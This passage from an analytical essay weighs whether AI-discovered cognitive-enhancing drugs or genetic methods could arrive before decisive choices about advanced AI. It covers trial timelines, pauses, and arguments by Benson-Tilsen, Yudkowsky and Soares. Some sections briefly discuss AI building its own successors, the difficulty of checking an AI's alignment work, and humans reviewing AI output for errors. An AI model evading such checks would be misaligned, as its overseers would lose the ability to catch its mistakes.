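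If the decisive choices come by 2035, whether a drug arrives in time depends heavily on details that nobody can predict well. With four-year trials, a project that starts in 2027 has 2.5 years to spare, while one that starts in 2030 is six months late. If the 2027 project's first drug failed after two years of trials and the company spent another year finding a replacement, the project would finish in mid-2035 instead of mid-2032, which is too late. Testing several drugs at once would avoid this delay, provided they did not all depend on the same mistaken theory.

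Slower discovery would also delay the drug considerably. If finding the drug and testing it in animals took five years instead of one, a project that started in 2027 would deliver it in mid-2033, mid-2036 or at the start of 2040, depending on its trials. All three dates are too late for choices made by 2030, and only the first is early enough for choices made by 2035.

These dates apply only to projects that succeed. The table can't be used to estimate the chance that an enhancer arrives in time, because nobody knows how likely it is that any drug can greatly improve reasoning in healthy people. If none can, shorter trials will only help researchers find that out sooner.

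### Starting with a drug that already exists

A company could save years by starting with a compound already in human trials. If a drug were halfway through 7.5 years of trials in January 2027, it would have 3.75 years left. Allowing half a year for uptake, people could use it from spring 2031, almost five years earlier than a drug not yet discovered. That would be too late to affect choices made by 2030, but well in time for those made by 2035.

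An approved drug with an overlooked benefit would be quicker still. If AI found the drug in six months, researchers tested it in healthy people for a year and doctors then prescribed it off-label, people could be using it as a cognitive enhancer by the start of 2029. This could succeed without faster approvals or changes in the law. However, many people have already taken the approved drugs, and they or others would probably have noticed a large improvement in their reasoning. A small benefit, or one that only some users experience, could more easily have been missed.

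No AI-derived drug is known to be in trials to improve cognition in healthy people, so the halfway case would probably depend on a drug developed for a medical condition. A trial in people with ADHD or narcolepsy would provide useful safety data, but researchers would still have to test the drug in healthy, rested people.

### Use by volunteers before approval

A few volunteers could take an enhancer long before the public. If discovery took one year, human trials would begin in January 2028, and six months of Phase I would give a rough idea of a tolerable dose. Researchers could then compare the drug with a placebo in the same 120 or so people, which in favourable conditions is enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. If they finished by the end of 2028, a small group could begin regular use a year before 2030, even if full trials lasted until 2035.

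Early use saves more time than any other change considered here. For a drug with 7.5-year trials, it brings the first regular use forward by about seven years. Discovery takes one year, which is half of the volunteers' two-year wait and a ninth of the public's nine-year wait, so faster AI research would shorten the volunteers' wait by a larger proportion.

The drawback is that volunteers would be using an unproven drug. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter Phase I are approved, so most compounds that people could take this early would later fail. The 120-person study would rule out some that had no effect on test scores, but it could not detect a rare side effect or show what happens after two years of daily use.

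The Petrie-Flom Center expects companies to press the FDA for shorter or smaller trials as AI produces more drug candidates. An enhancer that reached the public after such trials could arrive about as early as one that volunteers took privately, but many more people would face the unknown risks.

### A deliberate slowdown of AI

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most capable AI, ideally followed by an international agreement. A pause would delay the decisive choices, but it would help an enhancer arrive before them only if work on the enhancer continued.

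Suppose a three-year pause moves the choices from the start of 2030 to the start of 2033. A project that started in 2027 and needed four-year trials would deliver its drug in mid-2032, six months before the choices instead of 2.5 years after them. With 7.5-year trials, the pause would have to last more than six years for the drug to arrive before the choices.

The benefit disappears if the project cannot start until the pause ends. A company that needed a more capable model to find its drug would start in 2030 and finish four-year trials at the start of 2035, and people would be using the drug by mid-2035. The drug would still be 2.5 years late, as it would have been without the pause. A pause therefore helps most once a drug has entered trials, because researchers can recruit and observe participants without better AI. An agreement could also let companies keep using existing models for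 biology while stopping them from training stronger ones.

### A transition that lasts decades

The calculation so far assumes that people make all the decisive choices on one day. These choices might instead be spread over many years, and an enhancer that arrived too late for some could still help with the rest.

Suppose important choices come at a steady rate for 30 years from the start of 2028. A drug that arrived at the start of 2036 would be available for 73% of them, and one that arrived in mid-2032 for 85%. But if the choices were spread evenly over only the first five years, the mid-2032 drug would be available for just the last 10%, and the 2036 drug for none.

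Some choices will probably matter more than others, though. If a government hands control of its armed forces to AI systems in 2029, or one company gains a lead that nobody can challenge, clearer thinking in 2036 may change little. The percentages therefore probably overstate the value of a late enhancer. They could understate it if early decisions were easy to reverse and the hardest questions, such as how to divide the wealth AI creates, remained unsettled for decades.

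### If powerful AI arrives later

The final column of the main table combines fast AI progress in biology with slow AI progress in general. Every enhancer in that column arrives at least nine years before 2048, but this is less reassuring than it looks. If a project needs powerful AI to find an enhancer, and powerful AI does not arrive until 2047, the project has to start in 2047 rather than in 2027 or 2030.

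A later arrival of powerful AI therefore delays both the enhancer and the choices it is meant to improve. What counts is the gap between the day AI becomes good enough to find an enhancer and the day people make the decisive choices:

required gap = discovery + trials + uptake

With the same assumptions as before, the gap between AI becoming good enough and people making the choices has to be longer than 2.5 years for one-year trials, 5.5 years for four-year trials and 9 years for 7.5-year trials. If the gap is four years, only one-year trials are fast enough, whether it runs from 2028 to 2032 or from 2047 to 2051. Switching from the AI Futures Project's dates to the expert panel's is therefore not, by itself, a reason to become more optimistic about enhancers that depend on powerful AI.

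Amodei expects a century of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, which would mean 2033 to 2038 if powerful AI arrived in 2028, and 2052 to 2057 if it arrived in 2047. Some drugs could come earlier than others, but if people made the decisive choices within three years of powerful AI, most of the progress he predicts would come too late to affect those choices in either case.

The gap could even be negative. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace AI researchers before it outperforms experts at everything else. Before AI is much help in finding drugs for the brain, companies might therefore have to decide whether to let it build its own successors. The gap would be longer if AI became good at biology early, perhaps because a specialised system learned from a large new collection of brain data while general models were still improving slowly.

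If powerful AI arrived later, researchers would have more time to find an enhancer without it. A project that began in 2027 and took the usual 12 to 15 years would finish between 2039 and 2042, too late for choices made by 2035 but several years before the panel's median dates for AGI. Most projects would fail, but researchers would have time to try many approaches and to start again with what they had learned from the failures.

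## Whether an enhancer would matter for the AI transition

An enhancer that arrived in time would still have to improve people's thinking enough to change the outcome of the AI transition. Some of the people who most want smarter humans think no existing kind of drug can do that. Others think a much smaller improvement could be enough, since a slightly better decision at the right moment could matter a lot.

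### How much smarter people might need to be

Kurzweil predicts strong intelligence amplification, whereas today's stimulants offer at most modest gains within the present human range. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, argues for strong amplification in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He expects AGI to destroy most of what people value unless someone solves the alignment problem of building AI that reliably pursues goals people would endorse. He thinks solving it will require answering philosophical questions that nobody alive could answer in the few decades available.

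He therefore aims to create many people 7 SDs above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. If intelligence follows a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion is that able, so a world of eight billion people would probably have none. It would have about eight people at 6 SDs or above. He doesn't aim higher because larger changes to the way humans develop would bring more risk.

A drug as weak as today's stimulants would make almost no difference to that goal. If it raised general ability by 0.2 SD and everyone on Earth took it, the expected number of people above the present 7 SD mark would rise from about 0.01 to 0.04. Benson-Tilsen dismisses such drugs, along with brain training, as "weaksauce".

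The 7 SD figure is a judgement, though. He doesn't explain why 5 SDs would be too few, and nobody can calibrate an intelligence test to 7 SDs because no one that intelligent exists. The figure also depends on alignment being too hard for today's researchers. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion from January 2025, one participant argues that the field is young and underfunded, and that ordinary researchers could solve the problem with more time and money. If so, small gains would be useful too.

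### Algernon's law

Benson-Tilsen's overview also gives a general reason to expect little from simple treatments. The reason is Algernon's law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. In Benson-Tilsen's version, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably has no effect on the number of descendants people leave, or reduces it. So if intelligence is otherwise an advantage, a change that raises it must either have a hidden drawback or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

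The law fits stimulants well. People could have evolved to produce more of the signalling chemicals that these drugs boost, so there is probably a reason they didn't. Poor sleep could be one drawback, and the less productive searching that Bowman and colleagues saw in the knapsack experiment could be another. But the law doesn't predict how large a drawback will be, or whether a modern person would mind it.

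People could still improve on the brain that evolution produced, for several reasons. A brain that used more energy was a danger when food was scarce, but today most people in rich countries could eat more. People may also value clear thinking more than having many children, so they could accept a trade-off that evolution would select against. They can use materials that were never available to evolution, such as metal wires and radios, and they may think of better designs. Evolution also removes harmful mutations only up to a point, so parents who chose embryos could remove more. Finally, evolution may at some stage have selected against very high intelligence.

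For a drug, the most promising exceptions involve drawbacks that no longer matter. Benson-Tilsen himself includes one drug-like idea, which is to find a few signalling molecules that switch on large networks of genes and use them to return an adult brain to a childlike capacity for learning. Amodei has speculated about something similar. Such a drug would be very different from a stimulant, and perhaps the only kind that could produce strong amplification. But Benson-Tilsen says he has not studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense, and growing up may permanently remove some of the connections that such learning needs.

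### The case against starting with small gains

Benson-Tilsen thinks most effort should go into strong enhancement methods, which he defines as those that add more than 2.5 SD, rather than weak ones, which add less than 1 SD. He disagrees with developing a weak enhancer first on the grounds that it should be easier.

He argues that the hardest step for both is finding out what raises general intelligence in humans at all. Anyone who knew that could probably produce large gains. Most weak methods avoid the problem by improving something narrower, such as alertness, so they teach researchers little about how to go further. They also combine poorly, since taking more and more stimulants eventually makes people think worse.

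He also believes that each extra point of intelligence is worth more to the world when the person is already very able. He calculates that if 10% of the population gained 0.5 SD, there would be about 1.6 times as many people with an IQ of at least 160, while if only 1% gained 3 SDs, there would be about 50 times as many. By the same calculation, a drug that gave 10% of people 0.2 SD would increase the number of people above that threshold by only 13%.

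These figures assume that a treatment works as well for the most able people as for everyone else, which the knapsack results give some reason to doubt. How much the figures matter depends on how much very high intelligence is worth. Benson-Tilsen is right to care about the extremes if most of the benefit comes from a few exceptional thinkers, but the number of people above 160 is the wrong measure if most of it comes from millions of people making fewer ordinary mistakes.

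He still thinks a weak method that really worked would be excellent and well worth spreading. He also admits that treatments for adults have an advantage over his preferred genetic methods, because their developers could use early versions themselves.

### What small gains could do

A modest improvement could help by making many people slightly more productive. If a 0.2 SD gain made each researcher 5% more productive, a field of 1,000 alignment researchers would gain the equivalent of 50 new colleagues without finding or training them. But nobody has measured such an effect, and experiments testing existing drugs on people solving hard problems suggest that it could be zero or negative.

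The other possibility is to improve the thinking of a few people who make very important decisions. If five officials vote on two-way choices, and each judges independently and is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If a drug raised each official's accuracy to 62%, the majority would be right 71.7% of the time, or about one more correct decision in every 30. That gain would hardly be noticeable in routine work, but it could justify the drug if one of the 30 decisions was whether to let AI systems control weapons.

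In practice the officials would often rely on the same advisers and make the same mistakes, so voting would add less to their accuracy. Better reasoning would also do little for a minister who understood the danger but feared losing an election.

Gains between weak and strong might be a more realistic hope. A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's later essays suggests that an average rise of 20 or 30 IQ points could make a significant difference, because humans are barely intelligent enough to have technology. But a rise of that size would still be roughly seven to ten times the gain from methylphenidate, assuming that the drug's effect on test scores reflected general ability.

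### How long each route would take

Some routes to enhancement would take much longer than others. The dates below assume that work starts in January 2027 and that someone treated as an embryo can contribute from age 20.

| Route | What has to happen first | When enhanced people could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs | Nothing, or a trial of a new use | Now, or within about two years |
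| New drug | Discovery, trials and uptake | Mid-2029 to the start of 2036 if discovery takes one year |
| Gene editing in adults | A safe way to edit enough brain cells | No good estimate |
| Brain interfaces | Far more connections, with less damage to neurons | No good estimate |
| Selecting among ordinary embryos | Pregnancy and growing up | About 2047 |
| Heavily edited or selected genomes | 5 to 10 years of research, then pregnancy and growing up | About 2052 to 2057 |

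Gene editing could in principle enhance adults. Researchers would change many genetic variants in a person's brain cells to the versions that people with higher IQs tend to have. But it is hard to get the editing machinery into enough of the brain, and the machinery can damage DNA. Some of the relevant genes also act in childhood. For these reasons, Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is 2 to 3 SDs. That would be much more than any existing drug provides, but it would leave someone who started at the average far short of his goal.

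Benson-Tilsen doubts that linking a brain to a computer would help much with creative thinking, because nobody knows how to write software that does anything useful with signals from neurons. He thinks it is more promising to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the neurons learn to use the new links. Connecting parts of one brain would probably take more than a million connections to have a major effect. Current implants have fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people might need a hundredth as many connections, so it could come sooner, though it is unclear how much better the pair would think.

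Benson-Tilsen favours changing the genome before birth. Researchers already have scores that add up the effects of many genetic variants and explain about 12% of the variation in IQ. The expected gain from choosing a genome with a high score is:

gain in IQ (in SDs) = increase in score (in SDs) × √(share of variation explained)

He rounds 12% down to a ninth, whose square root is a third. A genome 10 SDs higher on the score would then raise IQ by about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. For the same increase to raise IQ by 7 SDs, the score would have to explain about half of the variation. Ordinary embryo selection cannot come close to increases this large, because parents have only a few embryos to choose from. The main technical obstacle to going further is giving the chosen cell the right pattern of chemical marks on its DNA, which an embryo needs to develop properly.

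In the comments on his later essay, Benson-Tilsen guesses that researchers could solve such problems in 5 to 10 years with about $200 million to $1 billion. A participant in the 2025 discussion estimated 5 to 8 years. A more sceptical commenter guessed that even a gain of 20 to 30 points would take about 50 years, expecting that society would first want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy, which neither money nor AI could speed up.

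The quickest routes to cognitive enhancement offer the smallest gains, and the route most likely to strongly amplify cognition is among the slowest. A drug that restored childlike learning or a breakthrough in adult gene editing could change this, but there is no credible estimate of when either might arrive.

### Whether AI would overtake it

Many people think enhancement is a waste of effort because it can't be ready before AGI, and afterwards AI will think better than any enhanced human. One participant in the 2025 discussion doubted that a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another replied that smarter people wouldn't have to control such a system if they could design it to pursue what humanity wants. That would only work if the smarter people were ready before anyone built the system.

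Benson-Tilsen disputes the timing. He sees a substantial chance of AGI within ten years, but also a substantial chance that it will take many decades. On the expert panel's forecasts, AGI would be slightly more likely than not to still not have arrived when the first strongly enhanced children turned 20. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the children would be decades too late. AI's progress in 2026 makes the panel's dates harder to defend, but it doesn't rule them out.

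The timing objection applies less to drugs. If a modest drug had a 30% chance of arriving in time and strong amplification had a 5% chance, strong amplification would have to be worth six times as much to be an equally good bet. Benson-Tilsen would probably say it is worth far more than that. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would put strong amplification's chance much closer to zero, and might prefer to work on drugs or on something other than enhancement.

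Another proposal is to let near-future AI solve the problem. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview was surprised that it didn't list this option, since AI might greatly shorten the research. Benson-Tilsen replied that AI might help with parts of the research, but that people probably don't need it and so should start now. He added that much of the work would still fall to humans, and that speeding up AI for this purpose would be a bad idea. The reader denied having suggested either speeding up AI or doing nothing in the meantime.

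The value of starting now depends on how much AI ends up helping. Suppose a genetic method needs 7.5 years of research, followed by 20 years for the children to grow up. If AI becomes able to do the research ten times as fast in three years' time, a team that starts today will finish in about 23.5 years, and one that waits for the AI will finish only about four months later. But if AI turns out to be no help, the team that waited will finish three years later. Starting early is therefore mainly a way to limit the delay if AI doesn't help. It would be worth more if the early years went into slow animal experiments, which AI could not have sped up much.

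The proposal works best for drugs, where finding a target and a molecule makes up more of the total wait. It also assumes that AI becomes very good at biology before it becomes dangerous.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Enhancement could also make matters worse by helping people build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen has written an essay on each side of the question, using "HIA" for human intelligence amplification.

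The optimistic essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), starts from the reversal test, a check for status quo bias. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so a higher level is probably safer.

The first premise is easy to dispute, since people who were much less intelligent could not build AGI. The test also compares two stable levels of intelligence and leaves out the disruption of moving from one to the other.

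Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. A person with a knife can easily injure someone, but needs a lot of knowledge to perform surgery. Similarly, people can build a harmful AI by trying many things until something works, whereas a safe one may have to work the first time. A greater ability to think ahead should therefore help safe AI development more than reckless development.

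He also expects smarter people to make wiser choices about whether to build AGI. They might see its dangers more clearly, including any who run AI companies, and other developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously more able than they were. If human researchers were already curing diseases quickly, there would also be less reason to gamble on AI. But that would take many enhanced scientists and many years, so an enhancer that arrived in the early 2030s would help little in this way. Faster cures also wouldn't remove other motives for building AGI, such as fear of a rival country.

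*HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), the pessimistic essay, collects ways in which enhancement could backfire. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them, though some concern him. A major worry is that enhancement would help AI research more than efforts to make AI safe. Theoretical AI research depends heavily on clever ideas and needs little equipment, so enhancement could speed it up a lot, and regulators would find such research hard to detect. Money and status would draw many enhanced people into commercial AI research. Regulation depends more on persuading people and giving them time to adjust, which extra intelligence might speed up much less.

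Extra ability might also help alignment research less than it helps research on making AI more capable. Researchers can usually tell quickly whether a new technique makes AI more capable, and others can build on it. Alignment researchers have fewer informative experiments and may have to understand many earlier failures before they can contribute. They also need patience and humility, which a higher IQ doesn't guarantee.

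If a drug made alignment and capabilities research both 5% faster, their relative progress would stay the same, but governments would have less time to respond. If it made alignment research only 3% faster and capabilities research 5% faster, alignment would fall about 2% further behind. The essay suggests that alignment needs a few extraordinary thinkers, while capabilities research can also use many people who are somewhat brighter. A weak enhancer could therefore be worse for safety than a strong one.

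AI already does a growing share of AI research, and the larger that share, the less a drug for human researchers can speed the research up. An enhancer that arrived late in the transition might therefore do less to accelerate AI, but people would still be making laws and deciding which systems to trust, and it might help them with those decisions.

Enhancement could also change people's values, or favour people with particular values. Benson-Tilsen suggests that early users might be unusually reckless, or might form a close group with the same blind spots. He compares people who become more capable without becoming wiser to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but a child's self-control. Drugs also carry the more ordinary risk of making users overconfident, as people taking amphetamine were about their test scores. But a person can stop taking a drug, whereas a change to the genome before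 birth is permanent.

A commenter on the essay objects that several million people already have an IQ above 145, yet hardly any of them work on reducing the risk from AI. This suggests that people fail to respond to the danger mostly because of their priorities, incentives or strategic judgement, and that a higher IQ alone would change little. It is good evidence against assuming that clever people will automatically choose to work on safety, but weaker evidence against giving an enhancer to people who already do.

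It is hard to tell whether a widely available weak enhancer would help or hurt the AI transition overall. Its benefits would depend heavily on who used it, and Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access would be impractical and ethically fraught.

### A use for the time gained by a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid part of this problem by proposing that governments stop AI development first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely sounds right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly believed they were close to making gold. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own errors before an experiment exposed them.

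AI companies hope instead that AI will do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. Enhanced humans would at least start with ordinary human emotions and motives. Yudkowsky and Soares still see a risk that enhanced humans would seize power, so they would want to choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in well-designed institutions.

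They write that enhancement can't replace a halt, and that making people smarter than Einstein is not "a plan for how not to die in 2028 or ...". Even if AI-assisted medicine produced such people soon, they would need years or decades to solve alignment, so they probably could not do it during a race between companies. If the first strongly enhanced adults appeared after 25 to 30 years and then needed another ten, the halt would have to last 35 to 40 years.

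An international agreement might not hold for that long, and the world could change for the worse in the meantime. A participant in the 2025 discussion feared that, during a long pause, permanent dictatorships would use existing technology to take hold in more countries. Treatments for adults would shorten the wait considerably. A new drug might be ready 2.5 to 9 years into a halt, though nobody has identified one that could make a person more intelligent than Einstein.

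A halt could also be useful without enhancement, if ordinary researchers used the time well. Some participants suggested organisational reforms to counter overconfidence, and these could start immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several options but say they are very uncertain that it would work. They are happy to cooperate with people who want a halt but oppose enhancement.

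A separate appeal, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites scientists, funders and policymakers to get in touch and offers to introduce them to one another. It also says that smarter people could help even if they never solved alignment, for example by designing better treaties. That makes weaker forms of enhancement somewhat more relevant, since negotiating a treaty probably doesn't require someone more able than Einstein. One participant in the 2025 discussion, whose company works on gene editing, argued for beginning before any pause because it would be unfortunate to get one and have no plan for using it.

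### Funding for enhancement

Little money is available specifically for enhancement as a response to AI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The fund describes intelligence enhancement as creating "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". The round covers technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results.

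The fund estimated that it would distribute $2–4 million. That is 1–2% of the lowest amount Benson-Tilsen thinks strong genetic enhancement might cost, and less than 1% of the cost of a large osteoporosis trial. The money could pay for laboratory studies or a small trial of an existing drug. The final amount may differ from the estimate. In 2025, the fund recommended $34.33 million in its main round after predicting $10–20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

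The fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026, but news outlets do not appear to have reported the outcome. Drug projects may have been less likely to be recommended than genetic ones. Benson-Tilsen, who was due to be one of the round's advisers, said beforehand that he personally was not very interested in projects that could produce only a small gain, though he would consider one with a good chance of a modest but real improvement.

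### After AI surpasses people

An enhancer could still be useful once AI is better than people at most intellectual work, because people might still have to decide what they want AI to do and whether to believe its answers. It would not let people keep up with AI for long, since a drug gives a one-off gain while AI keeps improving.

Judging an answer is often easier than finding it. In the knapsack problem, a person may struggle to find the most valuable combination of items that fits within a weight limit, but can check in seconds that a proposed combination is under the limit. Checking that no better combination exists is much harder. Similarly, officials given an AI-written economic plan could check its arithmetic and ask whether it met their stated aims, but might not notice that the AI had left out a better plan. People with better memory and reasoning could follow longer arguments and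 ask more searching questions, at least until the work became too complex for any human.

The clearest use for a weak enhancer may be helping people check the work of AI systems. Supervisors sometimes have to watch for rare mistakes among thousands of acceptable results, and sustained attention is one of the abilities that methylphenidate improves most. If a drug raised the share of errors a reviewer caught from 80% to 85%, the number missed would fall by a quarter. Other AI systems could do much of this checking, but people would still want a way to detect mistakes that all the systems shared. Developers could test such a drug by planting known errors in AI-written work and comparing how many of them reviewers caught on the drug and on a placebo.
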